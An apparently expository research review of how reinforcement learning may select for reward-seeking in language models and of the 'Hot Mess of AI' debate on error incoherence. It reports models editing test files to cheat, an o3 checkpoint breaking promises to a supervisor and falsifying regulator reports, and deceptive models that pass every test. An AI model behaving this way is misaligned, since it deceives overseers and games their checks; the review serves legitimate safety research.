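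The essay says not to take the details of its model seriously, since it assumes, among other things, that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not. In the discussion, one commenter wanted the model to include a cost for learning each skill and noted that reward-seeking might simply depend on local skill, in which case nothing in training would favor it. Another comment was that arithmetic also transfers well between environments. Varied training should therefore favor many general abilities, most of them welcome, and if these remove the advantage of reward-seeking, it won't spread. The essay proposes training simple language models in which researchers can measure the skill gap, learning speeds and transfer, then checking whether the equations fit.

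### Starting conditions

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts which patterns of thought a model will end up with from how strongly training selects each one and how likely it was beforehand. Under the replicator equation, the log odds at time t are the starting log odds plus Δt, the contribution from selection, just as Bayes's rule adds evidence to a prior.

When two motives earn the same reward, their relative shares at the end of training depend only on their shares at the start. If one starts at 1 percent and the other at 4 percent, and together they displace everything else, they will end at 20 and 80 percent. Such ties may be common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is just one of a family of motives that would do as well as possible in training, and that there is no special reason to expect it to emerge rather than the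 others.

The central point of *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* is that a motive that never appears can't be rewarded, so exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. The replicator equation doesn't capture this problem because it assumes an infinite population. In a sample of 800 attempts, a motive with a 1 percent share will almost certainly appear, but one with a 0.1 percent share has a 45 percent chance of not appearing.

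*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found this effect in games where a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favors switching to a hammer. Reinforcement learning generally improved the models' decisions, closing 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy. But when the original model rarely switched, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, even though the hammer was the better action and its Δ was positive.

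Developers can also try to change which motive training reinforces when an action succeeds. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable, so a model that exploits it is following instructions. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* that this may instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to the environments where the prompt appears. The rewarded action is the same in both cases, so the training score doesn't show which motive has grown stronger.

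### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish motives that produce similar behavior in training. A model that acts to please its grader should behave differently when it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else, so the paper measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

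The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize that as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking, because the model can act on a belief it doesn't mention. When the researchers gave two versions of OpenAI's o3 tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, 30 to 32 percent of the transcripts contained explicit reasoning about the grader, but 39 to 42 percent ended in an action aimed at the grader.

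Instead, they changed the beliefs by training the models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, in which the desired belief is true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe what someone prefers or rewards but never show an AI model acting on that information, because the model being trained might then just copy the behavior.

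One belief at a time turned out not to be enough. In early tests, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns only what the grader likes could similarly assume that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model about two parties with opposite preferences, and trained another copy with the preferences swapped. For a feature f of the model's code, their measure is

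gap = logit R(grader wants f, the other party doesn't) − logit R(the other party wants f, the grader doesn't)

R is the share of answers that have the feature, and logit R is its log odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader.

The features were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, whether to build a list in one expression (a comprehension) or with a loop, and whether the code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, included as a control that the model had little reason to care about.

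To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other kinds of task, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to users, even for the version trained to please users. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and this version had learned its new goal least well of the three, so the result may reflect incomplete training rather than a flaw in the measure.

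### Results from different stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a single o3 run that trained the model's capabilities without any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and tested every copy on 14 kinds of coding task.

Averaged over these tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, the leadership and the law changed much less. The grader's gap grew most clearly on the short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise. The evidence was mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma, perhaps because these tasks prompt less reward-seeking or because the models recalled the documents less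 often.

The researchers then tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report to regulators, also produced a small difference early in the run and a large one late.

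The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore made little difference, while learning that it rewards honesty made a great deal. This is what we would expect if the late checkpoint already assumed that finishing the task was what counted. (Both beliefs made the early checkpoint more honest than before, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.)

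All of this comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, though the two copies in each pair received closely matched training.

### Other models, and a failure to replicate

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when trained on coding problems with flawed tests. If cheating reflects a general interest in what the grader rewards, these models should also follow the coding style that the grader rewards, which has nothing to do with test files. Both followed it more than the original models did. On short Python tasks that allowed either comprehensions or loops, the average difference between copies in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had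 the independent impression that the training had affected Kimi less.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment that did not find the effect. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

This result is hard to weigh because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it. To tell which, one could train a version of Olmo to please its grader and check whether the method detects this.

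The null result may also be correct. Under the selection equations, reward-seeking stays rare if it starts rare, if it has little advantage, or if training ends early, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in any of these respects. Reinforcement learning did affect a related behavior. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that about three more weeks of it roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model remarked that it was being tested. But a model can recognize a test without being motivated by the result. Repeating the belief experiment on versions of the model from before and after those three weeks would show whether this motivation increased too.

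### Holding desire fixed and changing belief

The belief experiment is a test from decision theory. One can't distinguish beliefs from desires by behavior alone, so Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs and tried to keep their desires fixed. Similarly, one could correct the delivery drone's map to find out where it was trying to go. Højmark and colleagues also measured what the models did when writing code, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to stated choices.

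We can make the connection exact by using the formula behind MacDermott and colleagues' measure, in which the log odds of an action are β times its advantage in expected utility. Let w_G be the utility of pleasing the grader and w_D the utility of pleasing the developer, and let b be the model's habitual preference for feature f. In the copy where the grader wants f, the log odds of using f are b + β(w_G − w_D). In the copy with the preferences swapped, they are b − β(w_G − w_D). Subtracting one from the other removes the habit:

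gap = 2β(w_G − w_D)

For broken promises, the gap grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one. In these terms, the grader's advantage over the developer, β(w_G − w_D), rose from about 0.4 to 2.1.

The formula also allows a less worrying explanation. If late checkpoints acted more decisively on *all* their preferences, β would rise and the gap would grow even if the model cared no more about the grader than before. The small gaps between users and the leadership don't rule this out, because a model that cares equally about both will have a gap of zero at any β. Højmark and colleagues considered several alternatives, including that later checkpoints learn the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that none explains the rise. One could also check whether the different gaps all grew by the same factor, as they would if only β had changed.

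The experiment doesn't show why a model seeks a grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Only a model with the first motive should keep seeking approval after learning that the grader's verdict no longer has any consequences, so one could distinguish the two by repeating the experiment with documents that say the verdict has none.

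A simpler version of the measure connects these results to the selection equations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's blog, subtracts one rate from the other without converting them to log odds. If the model follows the grader in a share g of its attempts, follows the other party in a share d, and ignores both in the rest, the difference between the rates is g − d. For broken promises, this difference is 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one.

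If d is close to zero, these figures estimate how common the motive was at each stage. With a constant Δ, the replicator equation then predicts a difference of about 45 points at a checkpoint halfway between the two. Plain policy gradient predicts about 42, so this test wouldn't distinguish the two rules, but a result near 16 or 78 would count against both. Researchers could make the same kind of prediction for a later stage of training before running it. They couldn't do this from the reward curve alone, because a model that pleases its grader and a model that does what its developers want can earn the same reward.

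## The argument that language models are dynamical systems and not optimizers

A model that breaks a promise because its grader rewards finishing the task will tend to fail the same way on every run. Other failures are scattered, with a different mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind will dominate as models take on harder tasks. They expect more of the scattered kind. Their illustration is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They expect this partly because they regard language models as dynamical systems and not as optimizers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

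1. A language model that writes text or takes actions traces a path through a space of possible states, so it is a dynamical system.
2. Among all dynamical systems, the ones that optimize a fixed loss have measure zero, which means that a system chosen at random has probability 0 of being one.
3. So a model will act as a coherent optimizer only if developers put considerable effort into making it one. Larger models don't escape this difficulty, because they have more possible states and actions.
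4. Random errors also tend to build up along a path unless something corrects them.
5. So when capable models fail at long tasks, their failures should often be inconsistent and serve no particular goal.

Hägele and colleagues offer the theoretical steps as motivation and acknowledge that they did not investigate the mechanism. Their measurements could therefore be sound even if the argument is not.

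### The survey behind the idea

The idea goes back to a survey that Sohl-Dickstein, one of the five researchers, published in 2023. He wanted to test an assumption behind many arguments about dangerous AI, that a very intelligent system will also be very coherent, meaning that it single-mindedly pursues one goal. Four volunteers listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein asked the second group to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess".

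Within each category, the raters judged smarter entities to be less coherent. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and notes that people may see incoherence when they can't understand an entity's plan.

Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested other explanations for its result. Raters may have mistaken simplicity for coherence. For example, an oak tree can seem more coherent than a rat because its behavior is easier to describe, even though an oak in a box won't pull a lever that dispenses water, however dry it gets. The choice of organizations could also have skewed the result. An organization can become well known by being clever or by being well run, so a list of well-known ones will contain few that are neither. That alone can make the two qualities look negatively correlated.

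A powerful agent can also do harm without being very coherent. One commenter pointed out that people kill amoebas with bleach, although an amoeba probably pursues its few goals more consistently than a person does. Sohl-Dickstein allows for this by treating an agent's effectiveness as roughly its capability times the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold and the fraction halves, the agent is five times as effective.

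### Separating consistent errors from scattered ones

The 2026 paper replaces most of these judgments with a measurement. Suppose we ask a model the same question many times and score each answer by its squared distance from the right one. The average score then has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance measures how widely the answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the mean squared error. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 12, its mean squared error is 4 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its mean squared error is still 4 but its error-incoherence is 1.

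For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test, an automatic check on a piece of software, as 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for a single test is therefore p.

A model that passes a test 99 times out of 100 has an error of 0.01. Of this, 0.0001 is squared bias and 0.0099 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 99 percent. A model that never passes has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 0. If we add up the errors on many tests, error-incoherence becomes an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often. It therefore measures whether a model's failures are mostly on tests it can sometimes pass, which doesn't establish whether the model has a goal.

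In the promise experiment with o3, a kept promise counted as a pass. The late checkpoint's error-incoherence was 13 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 91 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. If the model was trying to please its grader both times, its motive didn't change. The second figure is high because the grader happened to reward what the test counted as correct.

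### Results by length and by size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each, so the variance in those answers reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

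On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Since models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were about as accurate as shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

One commenter called the main result trivial because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But a hard question can also lead a model to the same wrong answer every time, so the *share* of error that comes from variance didn't have to rise.

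*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises the more serious problem that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still hold, but longer reasoning may not be what makes a model inconsistent. Another experiment in the hot mess paper also suggests caution about the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may often be a sign that the model was already unsure.

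Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging divides the variance by the size of the group and doesn't change the bias. If the squared bias and the variance both start at 0.1, averaging ten answers reduces error-incoherence from 50 to 9 percent. An agent can't use this method for an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, because it can't undo the action and average ten attempts.

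The results by model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent ones on the hardest. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. Of the paper's three comparisons, only this one used actual language models. Sohl-Dickstein points out that the other two clearly link greater intelligence to more incoherent errors, but one is the 2023 survey and the other is an experiment with very small networks.

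### A transformer that imitates an optimizer

In the experiment with small networks, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate steepest descent, which always moves straight down the local slope. The function to minimize had four variables:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The minimum is at b, and the matrix A determines how sharply f curves in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, so the sharpest curvature is 50 times the gentlest and the function is shaped like a long, narrow valley. Suppose f has two variables, with curvatures of 50 and 1, and we start one unit from the minimum in both directions. The slope is 50 across the valley and 1 along it, so steepest descent goes almost straight across, even though the minimum is just as far away along it.

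The teacher optimizer took steps of length 0.005. The transformers learned to predict its next step from its current position, both written as digits. They then took 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points. They always chose the most probable digit, so a model's runs differed only in where they started.

We can interpret the results in terms of attractors. A perfect imitator would bring every run to the minimum, or as near as steps of a fixed length allow. Bias measures how far the center of the endpoints is from the minimum, and variance measures how spread out the endpoints are. Both were lower in larger models, but bias fell much faster with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

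In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the online critic RobertM objects that the small models were biased because they lacked the ability to stay on the teacher's path and so stalled, not because they aimed at the wrong target. This seems right, and it makes the experiment weak evidence about which goals a more capable model would have.

The training method may also have kept the variance high. The transformers were trained only on positions from the teacher's own paths, so they had few examples of how to recover after straying. Reinforcement learning might reduce variance faster because it trains a model on its own runs, including its mistakes. Still, the largest transformers followed the teacher's path almost perfectly in the example that the paper plots, so they are optimizers as well as dynamical systems.

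### What "measure zero" leaves out

The original blog post about the paper called language models "dynamical systems, not optimizers". The revised version says they are "natively" dynamical systems, which makes it a claim about what a model is like before anyone trains it to optimize. That is an improvement, but the contrast is still misleading. Gradient descent is a dynamical system, and so are the program that finds the square root of 2 and the Sokoban network, which searches for good moves. Being a dynamical system therefore doesn't rule out being an optimizer, so the argument has to rely on the claim about measure zero.

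We can check this claim on a simple family of systems:

dx/dt = ax + by
dy/dt = cx + dy

Such a system performs steepest descent on some loss only if b = c. Suppose we draw a, b, c and d independently from the same bell curve centered on 0. The probability that b exactly equals c is 0, so the claim is correct for these systems.

A weaker requirement is that (0, 0) be an attractor, which means that a + d must be negative and ad − bc must be positive. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the probability is 25 percent. If we instead pick a loss in advance, such as x² + y², and require the system to lower it at every moment until it reaches (0, 0), the probability is about 15 percent. Systems that steadily lower a given loss are therefore fairly common in this family, and only the ones that follow the steepest path exactly have measure zero.

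In this family, (0, 0) is always a fixed point. Most systems won't have a fixed point exactly where we want one, but they may have one close by, and small changes to the system needn't destroy it. An attractor is hyperbolic if small displacements from it shrink exponentially. In one dimension, the slope of the right-hand side must be negative there. For example, dx/dt = 4x − x³ has a hyperbolic attractor at 2, where the slope is −8. If we add 0.1 to the right-hand side, the attractor moves to about 2.012. By contrast, dx/dt = −x³ has an attractor at 0 that isn't hyperbolic, because the slope there is zero, and adding a term as small as 0.01x makes 0 unstable.

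For most purposes a system that ends up at 2.012 is as good as one that ends up at 2, and if 2 is a dangerous place, it is about as bad. An argument that rules out only exact optimizers therefore tells us little about either usefulness or danger. (This doesn't show that any language model has an attractor at a goal. The mathematics of hyperbolic attractors is for smooth systems, and it applies only loosely to a loop that produces text.)

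Hägele and colleagues also write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each variable can take ten values, there are 100 states with two variables and 10 billion with ten, and the system has to move the right way from each one. But a single simple rule can satisfy many constraints. The square-root program, for example, uses one formula to reach its answer from a wide range of starting numbers. Researchers have to test case by case whether training finds such a rule. Dash's grid agents often failed to learn one for just 64 squares, while the Sokoban network could still form plans on boards where the walls kept changing.

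### The critics and the replies

RobertM objects more broadly to the measure-zero claim by quoting Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, as do those that can do arithmetic. Language models do both because developers train them rather than picking them at random.

Sohl-Dickstein replies that this is his point, since developers have to work hard for almost any interesting property. But then the claim gives us no reason to expect optimization to be harder to achieve than grammar. It supports only the conclusion that optimization takes considerable effort, and as RobertM says, AI companies are making that effort.

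Sohl-Dickstein answers that companies work to reduce a model's total error and put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. But reinforcement learning probably does put pressure on the division. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, then under the replicator equation the pass rate p grows at a rate of p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward from a single attempt. Training should therefore progress fastest where the results of attempts vary most.

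Suppose a model passes each test in one half of a set 50 percent of the time and never passes the tests in the other half. Its error-incoherence is about 17 percent. If training raises the pass rate in the first half to 90 percent and leaves the second at zero, error-incoherence falls to about 8 percent, and the remaining failures are more consistent than before. If the model can pass every test in the set at least some of the time, error-incoherence may rise with training instead.

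Much of RobertM's criticism is about the word "coherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent has actions that don't fit together. The paper measures something narrower, and RobertM accuses the researchers of switching from one meaning to the other. In the discussion, one of them agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also noted that the paper did not study whether the errors *within* one run are consistent with each other. A model could pursue an unintended goal very competently in one run out of a hundred and still have an error-incoherence of 99 percent.

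RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, so its errors would count as bias. His reply holds only if the tests include a situation in which the model would act on its real goal. If the model behaves well in every test, the measure will show few errors.

Sohl-Dickstein conceded that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and the researchers revised it to clarify that they measure the makeup of a model's errors, not their number. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses the term "error incoherence". It still predicts that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

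Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but thinks this prediction goes beyond them. Kinne worries about models that gradually lose touch with reality while still looking consistent, and founded a venture to detect this problem. The measure counts such drift as bias when the right answers are known. But many real tasks have no list of right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used rigorously without one.

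The paper itself gives a reason to expect consistent failures in some cases. It divides bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what developers intended. More capable models should have less of the first kind of bias and less variance, but greater capability doesn't fix a badly chosen objective. If a grader rewards the wrong thing, a model that gets better at scoring well will fail more consistently. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises fit this pattern. Hägele and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

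### Long tasks in late 2026

The paper's tests used models from the middle of 2025, and newer models can work for much longer. The evaluation group METR compares models by their time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

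These results bear on the claim that errors build up. If a week's work consists of 400 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that never corrected its mistakes would have to get each step right 99.83 percent of the time to succeed half the time. Either the best models are that reliable or they notice and fix many of their mistakes.

Even weak correction can greatly reduce accumulated error. If each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100 without correction. If each step also removes half of the error left over from earlier steps, the variance never exceeds about 1.33. The system then keeps returning toward a stable state, so the dynamics of a system can prevent errors from accumulating.

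Time horizons need careful interpretation, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons also vary by type of work. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

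Models do worse on work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows whether the failures were consistent.

A time horizon doesn't measure how consistent a model's errors are across attempts either. A model that succeeds half the time might complete half of the tasks on every attempt and never complete the rest, in which case its error-incoherence would be 0. It might also complete each task on half of its attempts, and then its error-incoherence would be 50 percent.

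There is some evidence that failures on long tasks vary from run to run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The model's ability and the task's difficulty were the same within each pair, so neither can explain the different outcomes. Successful runs had more in common than failed ones. On 58 percent of the benchmark's tasks, successful runs by different models used similar sets of tools, with an average overlap above 0.6 (the number of tools both runs used, divided by the number at least one of them used).

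Researchers could calculate error-incoherence for current models by having each model attempt the same week-long tasks 30 times. The researchers would also need to read the failed runs, because a model that sabotages one run in a hundred gets the same score as a model that makes a careless mistake just as often.
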